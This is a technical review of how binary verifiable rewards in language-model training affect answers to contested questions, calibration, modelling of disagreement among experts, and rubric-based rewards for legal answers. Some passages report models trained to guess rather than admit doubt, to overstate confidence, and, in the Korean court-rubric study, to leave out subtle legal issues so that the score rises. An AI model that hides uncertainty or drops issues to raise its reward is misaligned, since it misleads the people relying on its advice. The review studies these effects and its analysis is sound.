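If the answer key comes from a randomly chosen lawyer, the expected reward R is 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. With β at 0.05, training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.2/0.05) = e⁴ ≈ 54.6. A model that starts with a 60–40 split, or odds of 1.5, ends with odds of about 82 and answers A almost 99% of the time. If the key instead records the majority's answer, R is 1 for A and 0 for B. The odds then grow by a factor of e²⁰, and the model answers B about once in 730 million times.

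A larger β would preserve more of the split. β would have to be about 0.45 to stop the model at 70–30 under the random lawyer's key. But a penalty that strong would also stop the model at being right about 50% of the time on a settled question that it initially gets right 10% of the time.

GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation, so these figures are only approximate for it. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) proves a similar result for GRPO with a KL penalty. When rewards are randomly flipped, accuracy settles above its starting level but below the level it would reach with clean rewards. Many developers now leave the penalty out, which is why Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) dropped it from their experiments in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*.

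*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to the goal of maximising expected reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but does not remove. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model gives answers in proportion to their expected rewards. With a random lawyer's key, this would keep the model at 60–40. However, a tenant who asks once would still get A or B by chance, with no sign that the other answer was available.

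A developer could also have the verifier accept both answers. According to the formula, the probabilities of A and B would then grow by the same factor, so their ratio would stay at 60–40 while indefensible answers disappeared. Actual training probably wouldn't preserve that ratio. In the idealised GRPO of Rad and colleagues, which has no KL penalty, the accepted answer that was most likely at the start eventually displaces the others. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that a small β also makes the model collapse onto a few accepted outputs if it can't represent the ideal solution exactly.

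### Why admitting doubt never earns the most

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model facing a right-or-wrong reward should never abstain. The paper calls a grader binary if it scores every response 0 or 1, gives at least one possible response a 1, and gives every abstention, such as "I don't know", a 0. The proof assumes that the grader is binary but leaves uncertain which responses earn a 1.

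An abstention scores zero, so any response with a chance of scoring 1 has a higher expected score. At least one such response exists, because every grader to which the model assigns a nonzero probability gives a 1 to some response. Even a guess with a 1% chance of matching the key has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Kalai and colleagues consider a model that lacks a fact, such as a stranger's birthday. The answer "Lawyers are split on this" is different because it can be complete and true. Their proof still applies whenever the verifier scores that answer 0, which it will if its answer key contains only A or B.

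They also surveyed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine use binary grading and give no credit for "I don't know". These include GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, which tests software repairs. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10, but an honest "I don't know" may still score below a fair answer that contains some invented facts.

Developers use benchmark scores to choose between models and training methods, even though a benchmark isn't a training reward. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors, yet o4-mini scores slightly higher on accuracy.

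### Commitment and confidence

None of this proves that binary rewards make a model overconfident. The reward favours committing to A, but if the verifier checks only the letter, "A, with 60% confidence" and "A, with 99% confidence" earn the same, because a confidence figure written after the answer can't change whether the answer matches the key. In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out that the reward doesn't depend on confidence and that nothing in it discourages confident errors, though it doesn't encourage them either.

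This changes if hedging makes an answer fail the check. A program that looks for a single letter may find none in "probably too short, though a court could well disagree", and a grading model may mark the sentence as not matching the key. Training then makes hedged wording less likely, just as it makes B less likely.

Confidence can also mean the probability a model assigns to an answer, regardless of how confident its wording sounds. The reward changes this probability directly. If training moves a model from a 60–40 split between two answers to 99–1, the model assigns 99% to an answer that only 60% of randomly chosen lawyers would give. The reward's effect on confidence stated in words has to be measured in experiments.

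### Calibration before and after training

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, measured both kinds of confidence. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, on mathematics problems with GRPO for about 120 steps, using groups of eight answers. They then tested it on five sets of mathematics problems, and the table gives the averages. The overconfidence score, the researchers' own measure, counts only bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The last column is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

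| Kind of confidence | Stage | Accuracy | Calibration error | Overconfidence score | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | Before | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Token probabilities | After | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated in words | Before | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated in words | After | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

During training, the model's average confidence on the 2024 AIME rose from about 0.88 to more than 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Ma and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse.

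Their results support a narrower claim. Accuracy on the same AIME problems rose from 27.5% to 42.5%, more than confidence did. Across the five tests, the ordinary calibration error fell for both kinds of confidence, while the overconfidence score rose for token probabilities but fell for stated confidence. By the published formula, the overconfidence score can't exceed the ordinary calibration error, yet after training the score is 0.362 and the error is 0.248. The researchers may have averaged the score over only the overconfident answers.

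The last column is more worrying because it shows that, after training, the model's stated confidence was barely better than a coin toss at separating right answers from wrong ones. *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs* (2026) also finds that GRPO harms calibration, mainly in mathematics, and attributes this to advantages that depend only on the reward. The loss isn't universal, though. In Ma and colleagues' tests on code, the trained model became somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones on all three sets.

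Without a term that rewards variety, any mixture of two responses that both earn 1 is equally good. Ma and colleagues also offer a proof that every optimal solution without such a term puts all its probability on a single response, which is too strong. Where GRPO settles on one of two such responses, it does so because of the path that training takes, as in the idealised model of Rad and colleagues.

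The best 2026 evidence that a right-or-wrong reward doesn't harm calibration comes from Yaldiz and colleagues. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 to answer commonsense questions and to label requests safe or unsafe for content moderation, using 500 examples for each task. GRPO lowered calibration error in all 12 comparisons. On OpenAI's moderation set, the largest model's error fell from 0.173 to 0.107, and its accuracy rose from 81.8% to 88.8%.

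The models' confidence hardly changed, though, and mostly stayed near 100%. A model that is always 100% confident has a calibration error equal to its error rate, which here would be 0.112. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from being right more often. Supervised training on the same examples brought the calibration error down to 0.039 with almost the same accuracy, 88.1%. (The supervised models answered without reasoning first, so the training objective wasn't the only difference.)

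Yaldiz and colleagues explain that the model reaches its conclusion while reasoning and then copies it into the final label, which leaves GRPO few uncertain answers to reinforce. On this account, GRPO preserves overconfidence the model already had. But Damani and colleagues found that training with binary rewards made calibration substantially worse on new kinds of task.

These studies scored each question against one fixed answer, so they don't show what happens when answer keys disagree. Bereket and Leskovec (2025) came closer to testing this in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" outcomes, and drew the recorded answers at random at those rates. The model stated the probability of a yes, and its reward was the logarithm of the probability it had given to the recorded answer. This is a proper scoring rule, so honest probabilities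 should have earned the most.

With GRPO, the model learned to output 99% for every category with a rate above half and 1% for every category below half, so it would have output 99% for a category with a 60% rate, as in the lease example. Bereket and Leskovec then trained a language model to predict the results of gene experiments and got a calibration error of 0.29 with GRPO, compared with 0.04 or less for three methods that don't divide by the standard deviation.

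Dividing by the standard deviation causes this. Once the model's predictions lean toward yes, its rewards vary more within a group when the outcome is no, so the division shrinks the penalty for having been too sure. *AlphaBet* (2026), which trains forecasting agents, leaves out the division for this reason. Leaving it out wouldn't fix a binary reward on the answer itself, since always answering A would still earn the most reward.

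### Calibration in finished models

Some reasoning models are well calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with similar models that don't reason at length and found the reasoning models better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. On trivia questions, one had a calibration error of 0.042, against 0.129 for its counterpart, at nearly the same accuracy. The advantage shrank when the researchers removed reasoning steps such as considering alternatives and backtracking. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) likewise found that GPT-5 had a better Brier score at its standard and high reasoning settings (0.117 and 0.121) than at its low one (0.141).

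This is a serious point in RLVR's favour, because RLVR encourages long reasoning, which may improve calibration enough to offset some of the harm. But these studies compare different models or settings, not one model before and after RLVR. Commercial models also get other training that affects confidence. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF also damages calibration.

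A single model's calibration can also differ greatly between tasks. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), the average confidence of OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested the same model as a question-answering agent. There, the model stated about 98% confidence but was right about 82% of the time. Across models from six labs, 72% of wrong answers came with stated confidence of 80 or more.

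*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but every model in the study was overconfident when predicting dates or yes-or-no outcomes. Good calibration on exam questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will be well calibrated when nobody can look up the answer, as with unsettled questions of law.

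Binary rewards don't always make a model overconfident, and the evidence of harm from before-and-after comparisons is more mixed than some paper titles suggest. But these rewards don't prevent overconfidence either, so a developer who wants calibrated confidence has to train for it separately or at least test for it.

### Two different failures

Calibration measures can detect when a model is overconfident, meaning that it overstates its chance of being right, but not when it leaves out the fact that competent people reasonably disagree with its answer. A model can have either fault without the other.

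Suppose the developer used the majority view as the answer key, and the model tells the tenant with 99% confidence that 18 hours was too short. If its answers to similar questions match the majority view 99% of the time, its confidence is perfectly calibrated. But the tenant doesn't know that four in ten lawyers would have given the opposite advice, and might reject a good settlement offer as a result.

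With answer keys from randomly chosen lawyers, a calibrated model would report 60% confidence in its answer about the lease. This is better, but the tenant can't tell whether the number reflects disagreement among lawyers or a gap in the model's knowledge. The same model might also report 60% confidence about a filing deadline that every housing lawyer knows, because it hasn't learned the statute well. Looking up the statute would settle the deadline, but it wouldn't settle the lease question, and the tenant would still have to decide whether the case was worth the risk of losing.

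The opposite combination is possible too. A model might give the correct 60–40 split among lawyers but put the probability that the court will side with the tenant at 95%, when courts do so in only 60% of such cases.

Adding a calibration score to the reward, or subtracting points for wrong answers, addresses the first failure. To avoid the second, a model needs some idea of how lawyers are split. Training that moves the model's own answers from 60–40 to 99–1 may weaken whatever idea it had.

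## Whether training on mathematics and code carries over to contested questions

A developer who worries about binary rewards on disputed questions could limit this stage of training to mathematics and code, where the answer keys are sound, and then use the model for legal work. The training might make the model more accurate on settled questions and better at writing long answers, but it might also make it worse at recognising where people disagree. Researchers have tested these effects separately, mostly outside law.

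### Changing the questions and the reward separately

RLVR and RLHF models usually train on different questions as well as different rewards, so comparing them doesn't show which difference matters. In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied questions and rewards separately. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, on 5,000 prompts each, with the same algorithm and settings. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, web questions from many subjects (mostly science and engineering), or chat requests, such as one for cheap places to stay in Hong Kong.

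The reward came either from a verifier that compared the final answer with a key or from a reward model that scored the whole response without seeing a key. In the table, the first two scores are percentages of correct answers. The chat scores show how often a language model judge preferred the response over one from an older GPT-4 model.

| Prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) | Chat (Arena-Hard) |
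|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web questions, verifier | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web questions, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

Accuracy in mathematics and programming hardly depended on the kind of training. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts were about mathematics or statistics, yet the model trained on the chat prompts scored within a point of the one trained on mathematics with a verifier. On the harder AIME problems, the model trained with the verifier scored slightly higher, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Mathematics training also raised the programming score by 24 points with almost no programming prompts, so accuracy carries over from mathematics to code.

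Yin and colleagues suggest that a good reward model may have learned to recognise correct reasoning. Alternatively, almost any sensible training may bring out abilities the base model already has. A thousand chat prompts were enough to produce most of the gain, and in the VeriLogic experiments on logic puzzles, even random rewards produced about 70% as much improvement as correct ones.

If the second explanation is right, mathematics training won't help much where the model lacks knowledge. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, the 4B model scored 43.4% both before and after mathematics training with a verifier. An 8B model gained only 2.5 points. Legal questions also depend heavily on knowing the sources, which mathematics training doesn't teach.

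### Why the verifier's gains level off on open-ended tasks

The model trained with a verifier scored at most 35.1 on AlpacaEval, whichever prompts it trained on. General-Reasoner-4B, an earlier model, scored 30.3 even though it trained with a verifier on 46 times as many web questions.

The verifier checks only the final answer, so a clear explanation and a muddled one get the same reward if both reach the correct answer. A reward model can distinguish them, but only if the prompts allow responses to vary. Replacing the verifier with the reward model raised AlpacaEval scores by 4.4 points when training used mathematics prompts and by 12.7 points when it used web questions. Chat requests allow the most variation, and training on them gave the highest score.

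Even the rise from 4.3 to 29.9 probably overstates how much a verifier improves writing, because much of it may have come from Qwen3-4B-Base learning to finish its answers. The model had not been trained to hold a conversation, and about a quarter of its Arena-Hard responses ran to the length limit. After mathematics training, only 3% did. When Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which already followed instructions, the mathematics verifier raised its AlpacaEval score only from 20.8 to 23.3, while the reward model with chat prompts raised it to 35.1.

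Training on mathematics can also undo some of the gains from chat training. The chat-trained model's AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2 to 52.2 after further training on mathematics with a verifier, though its Arena-Hard score hardly changed.

The chat scores depend on the judge's preferences, which may resemble the reward model's. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge, the chat-trained model still beat the mathematics-trained one on Arena-Hard, but its lead shrank from 15.2 points to 7.7. A judge may also rate a confident memo above one that gives the other side's best argument, so a high win rate is weak evidence of good advice on a contested question.

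### Exam questions in other subjects

A developer could extend the verifier to more subjects instead of relying on carry-over. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, used 638,000 Chinese university exam questions in at least 48 subjects, including medicine, psychology, economics, education and law. They removed the multiple-choice options so that the model had to write an answer, and a second language model judged whether the last step of that answer matched the reference.

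Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 15.0% to 35.0% with 100,000 training examples. Under a simple rule that checked whether the answer contained the reference text, accuracy fell from 26.2% with 20,000 examples to 16.9% with 100,000.

Su and colleagues trained and tested the model on the same kind of exam questions, so the result doesn't show that skill in mathematics transfers. They also tried two other collections of questions, but they trained a new model on each, so those results show that their grading model works on unfamiliar questions but not that a trained model does.

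Law was one of the most common subjects, but the published results group it with psychology, economics, education and others under "social sciences". Accuracy in that group rose from 14.9% to 38.5%, and the gain on law questions alone may have been larger or smaller. Evidence from within law is less encouraging. In the Thai experiments, training on ordinary questions about financial statutes made one model only slightly better at tax rulings and another slightly worse.

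The grading model agreed closely with GPT-4o about which answers matched the reference, with a kappa of 0.88. That figure doesn't measure whether the reference is the only defensible answer. One question quotes Laozi's remark that the sage knows the world without leaving home, and the reference answer is that this view "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding". That is a standard Marxist criticism, and a scholar of Daoism could easily give a different reading. The different reading earns 0, even though the question, with its answer options removed, doesn't indicate which tradition the examiner had in mind.

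Su and colleagues also tried a softer reward, based on the grading model's probability that the answer matched the reference answer. This raised accuracy from 27.3% to 31.2% with one training algorithm and made no real difference with another. The softer reward reflects the grading model's uncertainty about whether the two answers mean the same thing. If experts disagree on the question but the wording is clear, the reward will still be close to 0 or 1.

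### Predicting how people will split

Neither study measured whether a model can tell which questions divide people. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* by showing models a text and asking what share of human annotators would give it a particular label, a task called disagreement modelling. The researchers scored the models' answers in two ways.

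Let p be the share of annotators who say yes to an item and q the share that the model predicts. The variance of the annotators' answers is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even split and 0 when everyone agrees. Variance correlation is the correlation across items between p(1 − p) and q(1 − q). It is high if the model predicts more disagreement on the items where annotators disagree more. Distributional alignment is the average of |p − q|, so lower is better.

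For the lease on which 60% of lawyers say that 18 hours was too short, the variance of their answers is 0.24. A model that predicts 40% gets the variance exactly right but is off by 20 percentage points, because it wrongly predicts that most lawyers would disagree. A model that predicts 99% has a variance of about 0.01 and is off by 39 percentage points.

Ni and colleagues used five datasets. In one, annotators judged whether social media posts were hate speech. In three, they judged whether comments expressed positive, negative or ambiguous emotions, and in the fifth, which of two chatbot responses was more helpful. From each dataset, the researchers took 1,000 random items and 200 on which between a third and a half of annotators held the minority view.

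They compared RLHF models with RLVR-style models (DeepSeek-R1 and smaller models derived from it) at five sizes, from 8 billion to 671 billion parameters. The RLHF models answered either directly or after reasoning step by step. The table gives the average distance from the annotators' split on the high-disagreement items, calculated from the published averages for each dataset.

| Model | Without examples in the prompt | With five examples |
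|---|---|---|
| RLHF, answering directly | 0.260 | 0.243 |
| RLHF, reasoning first | 0.211 | 0.238 |
| RLVR-style | 0.246 | 0.264 |

The RLVR-style models did better in 18% of the 50 comparisons on these items (five sizes, five datasets, with and without examples). On the random items, they did better in 62% of comparisons on distance and 40% on variance correlation.

Reasoning helped the RLHF models in 70% of the high-disagreement comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. Making the RLVR-style models reason longer rarely changed their results significantly.

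To look for a cause, Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 and its RLHF counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave very different predictions. In 85% of them, R1's responses focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's discussed how people from different backgrounds might react. Both models were given the same instruction to consider disagreement. Ni and colleagues suggest that training on mathematics and code may have led R1 to focus on the objective parts of a prompt.

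In law, the same habit would mean assuming that all lawyers read "reasonable notice" the same way. But considering different backgrounds can also produce errors. No annotator called a post reading "DEFEND EUROPA" hate speech, but an RLHF model predicted that 60% would and an R1 model predicted 30%.

Much smaller models did better on most of the datasets after training on 1,250 to 2,000 items labelled with how the annotators actually split. A developer can therefore train a model directly to predict how annotators disagree, and *SHALA-LLM* (2026) builds such a target into the reward for GRPO.

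### How much of the gap comes from RLVR

Only the largest of the five RLVR-style models, DeepSeek-R1, went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek made the other four by distillation, using ordinary supervised training to teach smaller models to imitate R1's written answers.

The individual scores reproduce the 18% figure only if a win means that the RLVR-style model beat both versions of its RLHF counterpart. By that definition, R1 won five of its ten comparisons and the distilled models won four of their 40. If the three settings were equally good, each would win about a third of the time. R1 did no worse than that, so the poor overall result comes from the distilled models.

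This weakens the case that the reward caused the damage. Imitating long chains of reasoning may harm a small model's ability to model disagreement even if reinforcement learning didn't harm the original model's. R1's record is also weak evidence, since three of its five wins were by 0.006 or less. R1 also had some preference training near the end, so even comparing this pair doesn't isolate the effect of the verifiable reward.

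The high-disagreement items also favour models that always predict a near-even split. Since the minority on these items is never smaller than a third, a program that answered 50% every time would be off by at most 0.17 on any item. All six averages in the table are worse than that. When V3 and R1 disagreed, V3 usually predicted the more even split, which helps on a set that contains only divided items. Ni and colleagues point out that this tendency helps explain why R1 did better on the random items, where people mostly agreed.

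A lawyer needs a model that predicts disagreement about the lease and near-unanimity about the filing deadline. Variance correlation on random items tests this better, and the 40% win rate on that measure wasn't significantly different from 50%. None of the five datasets covered law, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The study gives developers good reason to test whether a model has become worse at predicting disagreement, but only weak evidence that RLVR is the cause.

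### Calibration and disagreement modelling are different abilities

Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning models are better calibrated, which seems to contradict these results. Ni and colleagues reply that calibration is independent of the ability to predict how annotators disagree. In their example, a model that gives the majority's label with 100% confidence has no calibration error, even though 40% of annotators chose the other label.

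Conversely, a model that correctly reports 60% for many such questions will match a majority key every time, so it is underconfident by 40 points on the calibration measure.

"Orthogonal" is slightly too strong, because the relationship depends on who wrote the answer key. If each entry comes from one randomly chosen lawyer, a model that knows exactly how lawyers split on every question will automatically be calibrated, since an answer that 60% of lawyers would give matches the key 60% of the time.

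But a calibrated model's confidence may still not match how lawyers split on each question. If half the questions on a test divide lawyers 90–10 and half divide them 50–50, a model that gives the majority answer with 70% confidence every time will match the key on 70% of questions, so its calibration error is zero. Yet its confidence is off by 0.20 on every question and is the same for nearly settled questions as for open ones. A developer who reports only calibration would miss this, even with the best possible key.

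### Tests on newer models

Later studies support parts of this account but address different questions. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven open reasoning models on short inference problems, each answered by 100 people. They measured the probability each model gave to each option before and after reasoning. In 19 of 21 comparisons, reasoning brought these probabilities closer to the distribution of people's answers.

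They then gave one model's reasoning to another model to finish. On one set of problems, the reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but 9% of the variation in how closely the model's probabilities matched the split in human answers. The choice of model to read the text explained 83% of the variation in that match. So reasoning mostly determines which answer the model ranks first, while the probability it gives the other answers depends on its earlier training. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, calls the evidence on reasoning mixed.

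Kamath, Madathil and colleagues (2026), in *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences*, asked people and eight reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to rate how likely one event was to follow from another, such as heavy traffic after an accident on the highway. Between 25 and 30 people rated each item, and each model rated it 30 times. The models rarely chose the middle of the scale. Their ratings matched people's least closely where people were unsure, and almost never varied as much as people's did.

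This fairly describes how the models answer, but it may underestimate how well they can predict disagreement. A model can give the same rating 30 times and still predict correctly that people would differ. Ni and colleagues found that asking models directly what share of annotators would choose each label beat repeated sampling in 98% of comparisons on high-disagreement items.

Disagreement between different models may be more useful for finding contested questions. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) had 13 models, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, classify texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most on the texts that also divided human coders. A developer could run several models on a set of legal questions and send lawyers the ones on which the models disagree, although models with similar training may all miss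 the same dispute.

The closest test in law is *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which used 110 US Supreme Court cases, each with one majority opinion and one dissent. Three annotators with legal training classified every opinion on 14 questions, such as whether it followed the text of a law or its purpose, and could answer "hard to say". Ten models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, did the same. All ten chose "hard to say" least often when the annotators agreed, more often when they split two to one, and most often when all three differed.

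These models evidently retain some sense of which legal classifications are difficult. But when Zheng and colleagues asked for a yes or no on the legal question in each case, without describing a judge, the models sided with the Court 91% of the time, even though every case had divided the justices. Zheng and colleagues attribute this mostly to recall of the actual decisions, and the yes-or-no format gave the models no way to report a split. When the models received a profile of a dissenting justice's legal philosophy, they predicted that justice's answer correctly 41% of the time, compared with 9% without it. The case for the other side was at least partly available to the models, but they rarely used it without the profile.

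None of these four studies compared a model before and after RLVR. Finished models also go through other training, so the studies can't isolate the effect of the verifiable reward.

### What a direct test on law would need

A developer could test whether the training transfers safely by training two copies of the same base model on mathematics and code, one with correct rewards and the other with random rewards. Both copies would then answer legal questions that many lawyers had answered independently.

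For the transfer to count as safe, the copy trained with correct rewards should be at least as accurate on settled questions and no further from the split among lawyers on disputed ones. Its confidence should be as well calibrated, and it should mention a strong opposing view unprompted in its written advice at least as often.

Yin and colleagues tested accuracy and general writing quality in this controlled way, but did not include random rewards or legal questions. Damani and colleagues tested calibration on unfamiliar tasks and found that binary rewards made it worse. The main evidence on disagreement modelling is still Ni and colleagues' comparison of finished models. None of these studies measured whether the training makes a model less likely to mention an opposing view in legal advice.

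The legal part of the test would be expensive. If ten lawyers answer a question on which the profession splits 60–40, their split will differ from the profession's by 0.12 on average, so even a perfect prediction would appear off by that much. The gap between the RLVR-style models and the RLHF models that reasoned first was only about 0.03, and detecting a difference that small would take hundreds of questions. Zheng and colleagues report that each annotator needed more than an hour per case. At that rate, ten lawyers would spend over 2,000 hours in total on 200 cases. Short questions like the one about the lease would cost much less.

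## Rubrics and model graders as rewards for legal answers

Developers can train a model on legal questions that have no single correct answer by grading its responses the way law schools mark essays. An examiner gives points for spotting an issue, stating the rule and applying it to the facts, so a student who reaches an unexpected conclusion can still do well. In training, the mark scheme becomes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a second language model judges whether each response meets each criterion.

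### From one answer to a list of criteria

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, define the reward as

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ),

where x is the question, y is the response and each w is the weight of one criterion. The matching c is 1 if the grader finds that the response meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. With a single criterion, "the answer matches the key", the formula reduces to the binary reward of RLVR.

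One of their medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The rubric has seven criteria. The two essential ones are using the right formula and recommending about 150 milliequivalents. Three are important, one is optional, and one concerns a pitfall, a common mistake the response should avoid. In training, these categories had weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9, so the weights of the seven criteria add up to 5.3. A response that recommends a different dose but meets every other criterion earns 4.3/5.3 = 0.81, whereas a binary reward would give it zero.

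Partial credit seems to penalize a dissenting doctor much less, but GRPO can undo the difference because it uses only each response's score relative to the rest of the group. Suppose eight responses meet the same criteria, except that three recommend a different dose. The five get an advantage of +0.77 and the three get −1.29, exactly as with a binary reward. Partial credit changes the update only if the responses also differ on other criteria.

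Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark from 1 to 10. This version did best, though it doesn't show how much each criterion counted. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 20,000 medical questions and, separately, about 20,000 science questions, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Compared with training on overall marks given without a rubric, scores rose in relative terms by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by 7% on GPQA's science questions.

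A smaller experiment helps to explain the gain. The table gives scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations that the researchers kept out of training.

| Basis for the grader's mark | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
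| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Giving the grader a reference answer produced about two-thirds of the improvement from 23.9% to 35.9%. The rubric also helped, but the best version still depended on a reference answer. If a model writes a legal rubric from a reference memo, the memo's conclusion is likely to become an essential criterion, as the dose of 150 did.

GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and the HealthBench test, so the trained model may partly have learned what that grader scores highly. This is less of a concern for the GPQA gain because GPQA questions are multiple choice.

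A detailed rubric can still be poorly founded. A chemistry question in the training data mentions "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The model that wrote the rubric gave a weight of 4 to explaining what immulcifiers do.

### Rubrics drawn from court judgments

Court judgments already list the issues in a case, so they can be turned into legal rubrics with little extra work. For *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, Lee, On and colleagues (2025) collected 24,406 civil and administrative judgments from Korean district courts and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each one into a tree. The claimant's demand and the court's order are at the top. The issues that the order depended on are below them, each with a party's argument and the court's conclusion.

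In one case, a family claims payment on an accident insurance policy after a death. The claim depends on whether the cause of death was sudden, fortuitous and external. Choking on food would be an external cause, but fainting from an existing illness would not.

A response can earn up to 10 points: 5 for predicting the court's order, up to 2 for mentioning the issues below it, and up to 3 for reaching the court's conclusions on those issues. With N issues, each mention earns 2/N points and each correct conclusion earns another 3/N.

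The tree also includes the losing side's arguments, so a response earns points for raising them. A response that raises one and rejects it, as the court did, gets full marks for that issue, while one that calls the argument convincing gets only the points for mentioning it. Training on this rubric should therefore teach a model to present opposing arguments and then decide each one as that court did.

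Seven licensed Korean lawyers, working in two groups, applied the rubrics to responses on 44 cases, and the groups agreed closely (alpha of 0.87). They checked whether each response matched the court's judgment, not whether they would have decided the case the same way.

Lee and colleagues wanted only cases whose outcome the law determines, so they removed judgments containing terms such as "negligence rate" and "compensation for pain and suffering", which suggest that the judge had discretion over an amount. This filter is useful, but it can easily miss disputes over what a statute means. District court rulings can also be appealed, so some of the recorded conclusions may not be final.

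Lee and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, with GRPO. Its average score on the test cases rose from 4.02 to 4.77 out of 10, close to the 4.82 of a model nearly seven times its size. Rewarding only the court's order raised the score to 4.31. The model trained on the full rubric also predicted more orders correctly than the one trained on orders alone. They ran each experiment only once, but the results are good evidence that a rubric can work better than an answer key in law.

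Training also made the model mention fewer issues. Lee and colleagues suggest that it learned to avoid subtle issues because a mistake on one can lead to the wrong order. The point scheme makes this plausible. Suppose a case has six issues below the order, and the model has a 50% chance of agreeing with the court on one of them. Raising that issue earns 0.33 points for the mention and an average of 0.25 for the conclusion. The order is worth 5 points, so the model scores higher on average by leaving the issue out if discussing it lowers the chance of predicting the order correctly by more than about 12 percentage points.

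The issues a model is uncertain about probably include many that lawyers disagree on, and a client's lawyer needs to know about those. Giving the untrained model relevant statutes and precedents improved its coverage and correctness, so combining this with rubric training might recover some of the lost issues.

### Graders that check answers against documents

Much legal work never leads to a judgment. A lawyer may only need to know what a contract says about late payment, or whether a set of search results answers a client's question. In *Building Reward Models for Grounded Legal Reasoning*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues built pairs of better and worse answers from existing legal question sets. The pairs cover whether the documents can answer the question and whether the answer is faithful to them, complete and legally correct.

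Open models trained on these pairs graded answers up to 25.5 percentage points better than general-purpose graders. The gains were especially clear when the search had returned too little information. If such a grader supplied the reward, a model could earn credit for saying that the documents don't settle a question.

Unsettled law is a different problem from missing documents, because the relevant cases may conflict even when a search finds all of them. A grader that checks completeness might penalise an answer for leaving out the conflict, but only if it was trained on pairs in which that omission counted as a fault.

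The legal AI company Robin AI has published a method for grading legal answers, which it used for evaluation rather than for reinforcement learning. *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, by Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025), describes how a language model splits an answer into separate assertions, tags each as correct, incorrect or irrelevant, and adds any important point that the answer missed. The company proposes using the results to decide which answers a lawyer should review.

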